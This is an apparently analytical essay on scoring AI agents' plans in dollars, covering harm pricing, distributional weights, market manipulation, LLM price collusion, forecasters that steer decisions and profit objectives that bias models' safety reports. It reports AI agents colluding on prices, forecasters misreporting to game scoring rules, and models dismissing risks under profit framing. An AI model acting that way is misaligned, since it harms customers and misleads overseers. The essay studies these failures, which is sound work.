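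A range is often good enough, however. Plan B earns the factory $1m more than plan A but damages the river. If the acceptable values for that damage run from $2m to $20m, plan A is better at every value, and nobody needs an exact figure. If they run from $0.5m to $20m, the choice depends on which value the programmer enters.

### Does a choice reveal a price?

Economists often answer that people put a price on such harms whenever they decide whether to prevent them. On this view, a council that won't spend $4m on a guard rail expected to save one life has valued that life at less than $4m, and would do better to state the price openly.

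A single choice reveals very little. If a town turns down $3m for a meadow, then the meadow is worth at least $3m to it, provided that the meadow has a dollar value at all, which is the point in dispute. If the town later sells a very similar meadow for $2m, no single rate fits both decisions. A long series of choices reveals a rate only if the choices are consistent and some sum is always large enough to make up for the loss. A town that would refuse any sum can be consistent and still have no finite price. The reasons for a choice matter too. A judge who refuses a $1m bribe doesn't necessarily value an honest verdict at more than $1m, since the judge may think that money has no bearing on the verdict.

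The economists' reply works better as a warning about inconsistency. Suppose the town regards any sum between $2m and $5m as neither better nor worse than the meadow. It could reasonably sell the meadow for $3.0m, buy it back for $3.1m and sell it again for $3.0m, losing $0.1m each round. A fixed price prevents this, because a town that valued the meadow at less than $3.0m would not buy it back for $3.1m. Broome's remedy is for people to stand by an earlier choice unless they are ready to disown it. A program that keeps a record of its decisions could follow this rule without a price.

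A made-up price can also give the right answer under risk. A puzzle devised by Caspar Hare fits the meadow well. Option X gives the town $3,001,000 if a coin lands heads, and the meadow plus $1,000 if it lands tails. Option Y gives it the meadow on heads and $3m on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, X's result is no better than Y's. Yet both options offer an even chance of $3m or the meadow, and X adds $1,000 for certain, so Hare argues that one should take X. Pricing the meadow at any value v also gives X the higher score, because v appears in both expected values and cancels out, leaving X $1,000 ahead.

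Chang notes that Aristotle took a similar view of money, denying that it could measure all value but suggesting that it might do well enough for practical purposes. A scorer can use a price for the meadow in the same way, as long as everybody understands that somebody chose the number rather than discovered it.

### Goods that a price damages

Raz also asks how people would react to being offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most would be indignant. He thinks that believing companionship can't be measured in money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money, or that someone who takes the offer is irrational. He thinks such a person has chosen a different kind of life. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

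Elizabeth Anderson argues that some comparisons have no point. If the only way to save a dying mother were to give up a friendship, most people would ask what they owe their mother and their friend, not which is worth more. Chang replies that people sometimes have to make the comparisons Anderson considers pointless, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing a common property.

In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel argued that markets can corrupt the goods they trade. Two studies support him. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About 51% said yes, but only about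 25% did when offered a yearly payment.

Both studies concern money that people actually paid or considered accepting. A scorer that privately values a friendship at $500,000 offends nobody until the actor makes an offer. If the scorer correctly predicted that a payment would halve support for the waste store, it would advise against paying. Better forecasts would therefore answer much of the corruption argument, and a dollar score could in principle include them. Raz's objection is harder to answer because he thinks the judgment itself does the damage. That matters little for a factory's purchasing system, which has no personal relationships, but it could matter for an AI assistant that decides whether its owner should visit a sick friend.

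Abram Demski's essay *Against money maximalism* looks at things people refuse to buy from one another. When friends watch a film together, it would be absurd for the loneliest of them to pay the others for their company. So nobody can earn money by being a good friend, and markets direct effort toward careers and entertainment that people will pay for. Demski also points out that if money were what people ultimately valued, trade would make no sense, because a sale only moves money from one person to another. The essay criticizes a way of thinking about capitalism more than capitalism itself, and it doesn't propose a solution.

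An assistant that scored actions by its owner's wealth would always score an evening of paid work above an evening with friends, because the score would leave out the value of time with friends. The owner could enter a price for each evening with friends, but there would be no market price to base it on, and friends who found out might come less often.

### Harms that violate a right

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling attacked cost-benefit analysis in a law review article, *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), and later in a book, *Priceless*. Part of their case is that people have a moral right not to be poisoned for somebody else's profit, however large the profit. Adding up gains and losses lets a large enough profit outweigh that right, and can therefore lead to recommending a plan that wrongs people.

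The objection is stronger when the people at risk haven't consented. The roofers whose wages help to set the value of a statistical life agreed to their danger. Nobody asks the people living near plan C's solvent, and they get no extra pay. Applying the roofers' price to them treats them as if they had agreed to accept the risk for that amount. Paying them afterwards doesn't fully repair this, just as a burglar who takes a television and leaves its full price has still committed burglary.

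The economist Amartya Sen similarly argues that the usual kind of cost-benefit analysis admits only a narrow class of values, because it values everything by analogy with a market. Suppose one plan exposes 100,000 informed volunteers to a small risk, and another exposes 100,000 people to the same risk after lying to them. If the plans cost the same and the analysis uses the same price per life, they get the same score.

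The rights argument is hard to apply to small risks. Anyone who drives a car puts strangers in slight danger without asking them, so a right against every imposed risk would forbid driving. Supporters of rights need a threshold for acceptable risk, which is hard to set without considering what people gain from driving. Many of them also accept that a large enough benefit, such as preventing a nuclear war, can outweigh a right. Their view still differs from a dollar score, in which a slightly larger profit always makes up for a slightly larger harm.

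Defenders of pricing, including Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, reply that a harm without a price often counts as zero. Carson made the same reply in the dispute over surveys. A contributor to The American Prospect's *Choice Cuts*, a debate that included Ackerman and Heinzerling, added that cost-benefit analysis is controversial because it makes people with other agendas reveal them. The reply about zero doesn't apply to a system with a rule that excludes certain plans, because such a rule can protect the river without a price.

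Officials can also avoid pricing a harm at zero or putting an exact price on it by working out how much value it would need to have to change the decision. *Circular A-4* (2023), since-withdrawn guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget, recommended this *break-even analysis*. In its example, a pollution rule costs $200m a year and brings $190m in benefits from preventing deaths. The pollution also makes 100,000 people ill each year for an average of two days. If the rule prevents all of that illness, it breaks even when a day of illness is valued at $50. If it prevents only a tenth, the break-even value is $500. An official who can't name the value of a day's illness may still be sure that it is more than $50.

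The same method works for the factory, where the owner only has to decide whether avoiding the damage to the river is worth at least $1m. It wouldn't satisfy Ackerman and Heinzerling, since it would still allow the damage if the profit were large enough.

### The same injury to a poorer person

Nobody can pay more than they have, so people with little money express a low willingness to pay even for things that matter greatly to them. Suppose the factory can send its smoke over either of two towns of equal size, and the smoke would cause the same illnesses in both. People in the richer town would pay $6m to avoid the smoke, and people in the poorer town would pay $1m. Under a score based on willingness to pay, sending the smoke over the poorer town ranks higher and counts as a saving of $5m.

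A World Bank memo dated December 12, 1991 took this logic to its conclusion. Lant Pritchett wrote it, and Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist, signed it. The memo raised the question of whether the bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries, and described the economic logic of "dumping a load of toxic waste in the lowest wage country" as impeccable. It gave three reasons: illness costs less in lost earnings where wages are low, the first units of pollution probably do little damage, and demand for clean surroundings rises with income.

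After the memo leaked in 1992, Pritchett said that it was sarcastic and that somebody had cut the leaked version to remove the irony. Summers told the Senate that no sane person favoured dumping toxic waste near people's homes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson have argued that the reasoning looks like pure economics but depends on strong moral premises. One is that a loss matters only as much as the money attached to it. A person can accept the memo's arithmetic and still reject that premise, but a program that maximizes a dollar total has the premise built in.

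Economists usually defend such totals with the *compensation test*, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers fully and still be better off. If sending the smoke to the poorer town saves the factory $3m, and its people would accept $1.5m to put up with it, the factory could pay them and keep $1.5m. But the change passes even if the factory pays nothing, in which case the factory keeps the full $3m and the townspeople are left with worse health.

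The test can also give contradictory results. In the earlier example of a discharge worth $3m to the factory, the people downstream would pay at most $1m to stop it but wouldn't accept less than $10m to allow it. The discharge fails Kaldor's version of the test because the factory couldn't compensate them out of its $3m gain. It passes Hicks's version because the people downstream couldn't pay the factory enough to give it up.

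The standard answer to the problem of poorer victims is to choose whatever makes the total largest and redistribute it through taxes and benefits. Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, replies that Congress often leaves the details of its benefit programmes to agencies, which write rules on matters such as who qualifies for housing or food assistance. Those rules are part of the system meant to do the redistributing. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center want to exempt tax and benefit rules from the required analysis. The standard answer suits a private factory even less, because the factory cannot tax its owners to pay the town, and nothing would lead its scorer to suggest a voluntary payment.

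### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

*Distributional weights* correct for income inside the calculation. They rest on the idea that an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. The 2023 circular let agencies multiply each group's gains and losses by

w = (y / y₀)^(−ε)

where y is the group's median income, y₀ is the median for the whole country, and ε, the *elasticity*, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. OMB settled on 1.4. Somebody on half the median income then gets a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and somebody on twice the median gets about 0.38.

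The table applies this to the two towns, with the richer at twice the median income and the poorer at half. It shows the harm from the smoke in millions of dollars.

| Elasticity | Richer town | Poorer town | Where the smoke goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 6.0 | 1.0 | Poorer town |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Poorer town |
| 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | Richer town |

The two towns tie at an elasticity of about 1.29. Since the injuries are the same, a person who cared equally about both towns would want a tie. The official value of 1.4 slightly overcorrects here, and 1.0 doesn't correct enough.

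Weighting dollars by income creates another danger when a machine maximizes the total. Taking $1m from people on twice the median income and giving it to people on half the median raises the weighted score by about $2.3m, although nobody has produced anything. The score would rise by the same amount whether a legislature moved the money through lawful taxation or someone stole it.

Agencies had long made a simpler correction for deaths by valuing every life the same, regardless of income. OMB warned against also applying weights, because that would correct for income twice. A single value has a drawback when the people it protects also pay for the protection. Suppose a safety rule adds $60 to a poor household's bills and removes a risk that the household would pay only $40 to avoid. An agency using the single value might put the benefit at $100 and approve the rule, although the household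 would rather keep its $60. This problem doesn't arise with the factory's smoke, because the victims don't pay for the protection.

The American experiment with weights was brief. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final circular was dated November 9, 2023, and first applied to newly proposed rules on March 1, 2024. In January 2025, the White House issued the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directing the budget office to revoke the circular and restore the September 2003 version, which has no formula for weights. The office did so in February.

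Economists still disagree about distributional weights. Opponents say that weights build one government's idea of fairness into what should be a neutral measure. But according to the circular, counting every dollar equally is also a weighting, with each weight set at one. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* argues that many agencies could use weights and that weights help overcome a bias against people with lower incomes. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, supports a revision with some caveats. A company could use weights in its own scorer, but it would have no reason to if it wanted to maximize its profits.

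### The price of everybody

The figure of $10m a life holds only for small risks, as the 2023 circular also warned, so it can't be used to price human extinction. Applied to the deaths of all 8 billion people, it would give $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times the roughly $120 trillion that the world produces in a year.

If extinction were certain, the $80 quadrillion figure would measure neither what people could pay to prevent it nor what they would take to accept it. Everybody's wealth combined is very roughly $500 trillion, which is about $62,500 a person and less than 1% of that figure. And since the dead can't spend money, no payment would be enough to make people accept extinction.

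Pricing a catastrophe makes more sense when its chance is tiny. Suppose a plan has a 1 in a billion chance of killing everyone. Each person might pay about one cent to avoid that risk, which comes to $80m across 8 billion people. A scorer that counted what everyone would pay could subtract that amount from the plan's value, and it would turn down a plan earning $3m if the chance of extinction were above about 1 in 27 billion.

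Even then, $80m is probably too low. It equals the price of eight separate deaths, whereas extinction would also prevent everybody who might have lived later from being born. Derek Parfit argued that this makes the death of everyone far worse than the death of nearly everyone, but people's payments for their own safety hardly reflect it. (Using the lower sums that people in poor countries can pay would cut the figure further, for the reasons that made the World Bank memo notorious.)

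The probability is an even weaker part of the calculation. No forecaster can distinguish a risk of 1 in 27 billion from one of 1 in 27 million, yet the first gives the $3m plan a score of about zero and the second a score of nearly minus $3bn. Rounding every chance under one in a million down to zero can leave out as much as $80bn of expected harm. For risks like these, the score depends mostly on how someone chose to handle unknown numbers.

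Any finite price also implies that a large enough gain would justify the loss. With human extinction priced at $80 quadrillion, a plan certain to kill everyone would still score above zero if its projected gain were $81 quadrillion. Nothing could really earn that much, but an entry in an account can be any size. In the coffee simulation, two AI agents sold each other a kilogram of beans for $12,000.

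## When the system moves the number it is scored by

The two coffee agents had to cooperate to inflate the price of their beans, but a system that owns something with a market price can sometimes inflate its score alone. A forecaster inside the system can steer the choice toward plans that make its record look better, and a profit goal can bias an estimate of risk. Pricing the river more carefully fixes none of these problems, because they arise when somebody acts on the score or is judged by it.

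### Buying to push up a price

Suppose a firm owns 1 million units of a digital token that last sold for $1.00, and its scorer values holdings at the latest price. The planner proposes buying 20,000 more. Few people are selling, so the purchase raises the price to $1.20, and the firm pays $1.10 on average, or $22,000 in all. Its 1,020,000 tokens are now worth $1,224,000 on paper. After subtracting the $22,000, the firm looks $202,000 richer, so the plan's score is $202,000.

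The firm can't spend this gain. If it resells the 20,000 tokens, the price drops back to $1.00, and if it tries to sell the whole million, the price drops much further. A scorer that valued the tokens at what they would sell for would score the plan at about zero, or slightly less after fees. Valuing them at the latest price is an understandable mistake, though, because US accounting standards tell companies to value actively traded shares at the price times the number held, with no discount for a holding too large to sell at that price.

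A paper gain can also become real if somebody lends against it. Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange whose software let customers borrow in proportion to the value of their accounts. On October 11, 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to sell himself a huge number of contracts that would gain if Mango's own token rose. He then bought the token on several exchanges, and its price rose more than tenfold within an hour. The software valued his contracts at the new price and let him withdraw about $110m of other people's cryptocurrency as a loan, which he did not intend to repay. He later returned about $67m under a deal with the platform's members, and said publicly that his "highly profitable trading strategy" had been legal.

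US agents arrested Eisenberg that December. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to hold the trial, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because prosecutors hadn't proved that he told Mango anything false. Mango's software had no rule against what he did and didn't require him to promise repayment. The judge did not say that moving the price was lawful, but the case shows how uncertain it can be that a court will punish such a trade. That uncertainty lowers the expected penalty that a dollar score would subtract.

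### Prices that sellers hold up

The best argument for scoring in dollars was that a price carries information about scarcity, for example, that a flooded mine has cut the supply of copper. When two sellers' software keeps a price high, the extra cash is real, but the high price harms customers and carries less of that information.

The agents in the vending simulations fixed prices by email. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that language models can reach high prices without exchanging messages. Two copies of GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 rounds. They saw each other's past prices and were told to maximize long-run profit, and nothing in their instructions suggested cooperating. In this market, a product that costs $1 to make would sell for about $1.47 under ordinary competition and about $1.92 if one company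 owned both firms. Across 42 runs, prices typically settled above the competitive level. Under the instructions that stressed profit most, total profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. A second version of the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units, and it led to prices that were lower but still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents priced as they did. They restarted the runs from an early round, with an agent's notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices were then substantially higher. The agents' stated worry about price wars therefore affects what they charge, but this doesn't show that a rival would have started one.

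The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found a similar pattern in simulated financial trading. Their simulated traders had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error how aggressively to use it. They came to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition, which kept profits high for all of them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) summarizes two ways this happened. When there was little random trading in the market, the traders learned to punish anyone who traded too aggressively. When there was a lot, they stopped placing aggressive orders after some had lost money through bad luck.

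The difference matters because a cartel normally depends on the threat of punishment. If nobody would punish a cheat, a single seller can break the high price by undercutting it. Tran and Yu test for this by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and comparing what its rival does in the copy and the original. They trained small language models against different opponents in the same pricing game, then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run of each kind.

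| Opponent during training | Price of a product that costs $1 | Rival's response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | about $1.50 | none |
| A program that copies the model's last price | about $2.00 | none |
| A program that often undercuts | about $2.00 | matches it in full |

The last two pairs charge the same price and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so nobody could tell the pairs apart by looking at their accounts. In the middle row, however, undercutting the rival is profitable. By the game's demand formula, a firm that cuts its price from $2.00 to $1.80 earns 26% more in that round if its rival doesn't react. The model had learned to avoid cuts that a rival might punish, but it hadn't learned to punish a rival's cuts. In the bottom row the cut loses money, but this held in only four of nine runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

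The same test changes how to read some earlier evidence. In Tran and Yu's version of the trading market, trial-and-error learning closed 86% of the gap between competition and a full cartel, but rivals never reacted when one cheated. They also found that a model told to care only about the current round produced the statistical pattern that Fish and colleagues had read as a sign of punishment. Fish and colleagues report that their findings hold for the newer GPT-5.2. Tran and Yu found that GPT-5.2 punishes price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. Their sessions were shorter and used only one of the two sets of instructions, so whether the findings hold for GPT-5.2 is still an open question.

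Customers pay $2.00 in either case. A competition authority would care whether that price was enforced, because an unenforced price might collapse as soon as one firm switched to a scorer that tested a price cut and recorded the higher profit.

### Betting on a forecast to change it

A scorer also needs the probabilities of events that affect a plan's profit, and it might take them from a *prediction market*, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1, a price of 17 cents suggests a 17% chance. Suppose a ban on plan C's solvent would cost the factory $2m. If the market puts the chance of a ban at 17%, plan C's score falls from $2.3m to $1.96m, just below plan A's $2.0m. At 12%, plan C scores $2.06m and beats plan A. The solvent's manufacturer would therefore benefit if the market's estimate fell by five points, and so would anyone inside the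 firm whose bonus depends on plan C.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made pushes of this size. In each of 817 markets on the site Manifold, they randomly chose to buy until the price rose five points, sell until it fell five points, or do nothing. The gap between the raised and lowered markets therefore started at 10 points, then shrank to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, more activity or an outside forecast for comparison.

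The markets were small, with an average of 27 traders, and most of the money was a site currency that users could only give to charity. The researchers left out any market that would have cost more than the equivalent of $2 to move. A later round with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. These results don't show that $2 would move a market on a presidential election, but a market on banning one industrial solvent would probably be more like the ones in the experiment.

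The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that people worry too much about manipulation of prediction markets. In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, he says that manipulators are willing to lose money, so the prospect of them draws in informed traders who want to win it. A particular purchase can still move the price, but the market is more accurate on average because people expect manipulation. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) derives this from a formal model. In the model, greater uncertainty among other traders about which price the manipulator wants can improve accuracy, because it raises the reward for being informed.

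Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues gave some traders a reason to mislead people who were forecasting from the prices. Those traders tried, but Hanson interprets the laboratory work as confirming that manipulators fail to hurt accuracy. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, however, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators can make a market useless and mislead the forecasters who rely on it.

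The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Hanson's mechanism needs traders who expect a manipulator and have enough to gain from learning the truth. On Manifold, hardly anyone had a reason to research an unexplained five-point move for a dollar or two. In a large market with real money, the correction should come much faster. But the manipulator's budget also grows with the money at stake in the decision. A manufacturer that earns $1m if the factory chooses its solvent can afford to lose $100,000 on bets, and traders may not correct the price until after the factory has placed its order.

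Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers who suspected manipulation made too little use of market prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### The forecast nobody checks

Hanson also proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would happen under each available choice. Once the choice is made, the market pays out on the option taken and cancels the bets on the others. A dollar scorer similarly forecasts the result of every plan on the list, but the actor carries out only one, so only that forecast can be checked against the accounts.

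Suppose a pump breaks, and the factory can try repair A, which works 60% of the time, or repair B, which works 5% of the time. A forecaster states a probability of success for each, and the factory tries the repair with the higher stated probability. The forecaster then earns 1 minus the squared error, where a working pump counts as 1 and a broken one as 0. This payment is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning the forecaster earns the most on average by being honest when the forecast can't affect what happens.

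If the forecaster is honest, the factory tries A. The error is 0.4 when the repair works and 0.6 when it doesn't, so the expected payment is

1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.76

If the forecaster reports A as 0%, the factory tries B. The forecast of 5% for B is honest and usually almost right, and the expected payment is

1 − (0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05²) = 0.95

The factory's chance of a working pump has fallen from 60% to 5%, and the forecaster has a better record than before. Nobody tries repair A, so nobody learns that the forecast for it was false. The forecaster wouldn't gain by overstating B's chance of success instead. If it reported A honestly, it would have to put B above 60% to get B chosen. The factory would then check that forecast, and the payment would be less than 0.65.

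*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, 2010) proves that if a decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee an honest forecast from a single forecaster.

One remedy is to choose the worse-looking option some of the time, so that a lie might be found out. With the payment above, the factory would have to do this in about a third of cases before honesty earned more than lying. It can do this far less often if it scales up the payment whenever it takes an unlikely option. For instance, if it tries the worse-looking repair 1% of the time, it multiplies the payment in those cases by about 100. This is tolerable for pumps but a bad idea when the list includes a plan that might poison a town, because the actor must sometimes carry out that plan.

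The factory could also let the forecaster choose the repair and reward it in proportion to the result. The forecaster would then choose A. In a system scored in dollars, the result is profit, so rewarding the forecaster this way gives it a reason to push up token prices and play down risks.

This problem can arise without any intent on the model's part. Suppose a company tests twenty forecasting models and keeps the one with the best record. If one model is too pessimistic about uncertain plans, the company will mostly carry out predictable ones, and that model's record will look excellent. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection among the ways a forecaster could come to steer decisions. Another is that a model trained only on past events, which its forecasts couldn't influence, might behave differently once its forecasts can influence what happens.

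### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the event it describes. Suppose the factory is the main customer of a struggling supplier. If the scorer puts the supplier's chance of bankruptcy below 50%, the factory keeps ordering and the true chance is 10%. If the scorer puts it at 50% or more, the factory buys elsewhere and the true chance is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are therefore both accurate once announced. Under the scoring rule above, the first scores 0.91 on average and the second 0.99, because nearly certain outcomes are easier to predict. A forecaster that maximizes its average score will announce 99%, and the supplier will almost certainly go bankrupt.

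The highest-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. Suppose the chance of bankruptcy is 30% plus half of the scorer's announced forecast. Only a forecast of 60% matches the resulting chance, and it scores 0.76 on average. Announcing 100% makes the chance 80% and scores 0.80 on average.

Asking separate questions removes this problem. The factory can ask for the chance of bankruptcy if it keeps ordering and the chance if it stops. Its reaction is then part of the question, so the answer can't affect the outcome by changing that reaction. But the factory will act on only one of the two answers, which brings back the problem of the pump.

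Hudson proposes to solve both problems by making two forecasters compete. Both forecast every option, and each earns its own score minus the other's. Where they disagree, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast. Suppose both report that repair A has a 0% chance of working. The factory tries B, they do equally well, and each earns zero. If one switches to the honest forecast of 60%, the factory tries A. The honest forecaster then scores 0.76 on average and the other 0.40, so the honest one gains 0.36 and the other loses 0.36. If both are honest, each earns zero whichever repair the factory tries, so neither gains by steering the choice.

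Hudson proves that when neither forecaster can do better by changing its own report, the decision maker picks the option it would have chosen had it known the truth, and the forecasts for that option are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one can achieve that, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proposal also worked in a small simulation with eight possible actions. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under competition, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competition could also train a model to stop steering after it had learned to do so, and one version of competition did this faster than removing the model's influence on the choice.

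The proof assumes that both forecasters know the same things. If repair B in the example instead works 55% of the time, but the second forecaster wrongly believes it never works, the first can report B as 61%, just above A. The factory then tries B, and the first forecaster outscores its rival by about 0.30, whereas an honest report would have earned it nothing. The factory's chance of a successful repair falls by only five points here, but a forecaster gains most by steering toward whatever its rival understands least. Training two copies of one model should keep such differences in knowledge small. Hudson got good results with copies that made slightly different predictions, but nobody yet knows how well this holds outside a toy problem.

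### A profit goal and a safety report

A dollar scorer must also estimate a plan's risk. Suppose a plan earns $2.6m and carries a 5% chance of a $20m accident that the firm would have to pay for. It scores $1.6m and loses to plan A. If the scorer underestimates the chance at 2%, the plan scores $2.2m and wins. An experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) suggests that a single paragraph about profit can bias a language model's judgment of risk.

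In the experiment, eight models acted as the financial assistant at an invented cleaning-products manufacturer with $85m in revenue. Each model read one of three reports. In the first, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters. In the second, near-accidents were several times as frequent on the night shift as on the other shifts. In the third, a new cleaner's eye-irritation score was exactly on the line between two hazard classes. Each report also quoted a company expert who gave a reassuring explanation, such as that the night shift was simply better at reporting.

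In a third of the trials, the instructions contained no objective. In another third, an added paragraph said that the primary objective was to maximize profitability, and that the company would judge the model on how well it avoided escalating routine matters and missing serious ones. In the last third, the instructions also spelled out the costs of both mistakes. No version told the models to ignore a danger. The experiment repeated every combination 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models, one of which was among the eight tested, classified the answers.

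The profit paragraph raised the share of answers that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and cut the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. Spelling out both costs weakened the effect only a little, if at all: dismissals still rose by 5.4 points, and 66.0% of answers recommended telling the board. More than 99% of the models' reasoning mentioned the danger whatever the instructions, but the models used the company's finances differently. The share of reasoning that used a financial argument to dismiss the risk rose from 24% without an objective to 36% with the profit objective. Arguments that an accident would cost more than an investigation became less common.

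Individual models differed widely from the average. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini became more dismissive by over 15 points, and DeepSeek-R1 by about 12. Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. Because only eight models were tested and they varied so much, the average is less certain than 3,600 trials might suggest. One of So's five statistical checks gives a p-value of 0.060, just above the usual threshold for significance. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini shrank from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. All eight models are old by late 2026 standards, so a company would have to test its own.

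The profit paragraph also told the models not to escalate routine matters, which might have caused the effect by itself. A separate study of 3,240 trials on four models therefore removed that instruction and varied only the objective. The table shows the change in risk-dismissing answers compared with giving the models no objective. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the objective had no effect.

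| Objective | Change in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 | 0.027 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

An objective that mentioned only safety made no detectable difference, so merely having an objective doesn't explain the shift. The result for "profit plus safety" is the most useful one for companies, which will rarely want to give up profit as a goal. The shift of 6.4 points just misses the usual threshold for significance, but with about 360 trials for each objective, it is also too close to the 8.3 points for profit alone to show that adding the word "safety" helped.

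The reports in So's study were deliberately ambiguous, so a competent reviewer could have gone either way. Some of the extra dismissals may therefore have been correct, and the 6.8 points are not a count of mistakes. Every model raised the alarm about clear dangers, such as an immediate fire hazard, whatever its instructions. In So's view, companies routinely use profit-first language without wanting warnings to disappear, so a model given such instructions isn't merely obeying them when it sends the board fewer warnings. That seems right for a scorer in particular, because the formula already counts profit, and a scorer that also lowers its estimate of the danger to favor profit counts it twice.

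### If the scorer is honest

The obvious protection is a scorer that reports what it actually expects, can't trade or send messages, is never shown the firm's objective, and was trained only on how accurately it predicted past events. The bias that So measured should then mostly go away, since it came from the objective in the instructions. The forecaster would also have no reason to lie about the pump.

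Even an honest scorer makes mistakes, and some are easier to correct than others. If it overrates a plan, the actor tries the plan and the error shows up in the accounts, but if it underrates a good plan, the actor never tries it and the error can last for years. An honest forecast can also ruin the supplier, because a 99% chance of failure is a truthful answer if the factory will act on that forecast and cause the failure.

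Choosing the plan with the highest score adds another bias, which James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) named the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose a factory compares ten plans that would each earn $2.0m, and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.5m. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, or $0.77m. Although the scores are right on average across all ten plans, the winning plan's expected score is therefore $2.77m, which is $0.77m more than it would earn. The bias favours unfamiliar plans, where errors are largest, and those may also be the plans whose harm nobody has studied. A firm can correct for it by adjusting uncertain scores toward the average, if it knows how uncertain they are.

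Even if the firm isolates the scorer, a planner trained to propose plans that score well will get better at finding whatever the scorer overrates. The planner also writes the descriptions that the scorer reads, and it can learn that including a reassuring sentence from an expert raises the score.

Honest scoring helps least when the system can move market prices. If the score values holdings at the latest price, an honest scorer will correctly predict that buying 20,000 tokens adds $202,000. Counting only cash, or what the holdings would sell for, removes that plan from the top of the list. But it doesn't address the two sellers charging $2.00, whose extra profit is cash, or the Mango trade, which an honest scorer would have valued at tens of millions of dollars.

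## Shadow prices: charging the score for harm

Even an honest scorer ranks plan B first, because the formula leaves out harm to the river. The most direct fix is to subtract a charge from the score for each unit of harm. If the factory's owner has already decided how much harm to allow, a little calculus gives the size of the charge, and nobody has to survey people about what the river is worth.

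### The price hidden in a cap

Suppose discharging x thousand tonnes of waste a year earns the factory 12x − x² million dollars. Each extra tonne earns less than the one before, because the factory first dumps whatever costs most to treat. The gain from discharging slightly more is the slope of the curve, 12 − 2x, which falls to zero at x = 6. With no limit, the factory discharges 6 thousand tonnes and earns $36m.

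Now the owner caps the discharge at 4. Profit falls to $32m, and the slope at that point is 12 − 8 = 4, so permission to discharge one more tonne would add about $4,000. That is the cap's *shadow price*: the profit gained, at the margin, from relaxing it. Here it is $4m per thousand tonnes. (A whole extra thousand tonnes would add only $3m, because the slope falls along the way.)

The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange's method gives the same number. It combines the profit and the cap in one expression,

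L = 12x − x² − λ(x − 4)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as a charge on discharge. For any λ, the best x satisfies 12 − 2x − λ = 0, and x = 4 requires λ = 4. With that charge, the score becomes 12x − x² − 4x = 8x − x², which is highest at x = 4. The scorer now chooses 4 by itself, although the program contains no cap.

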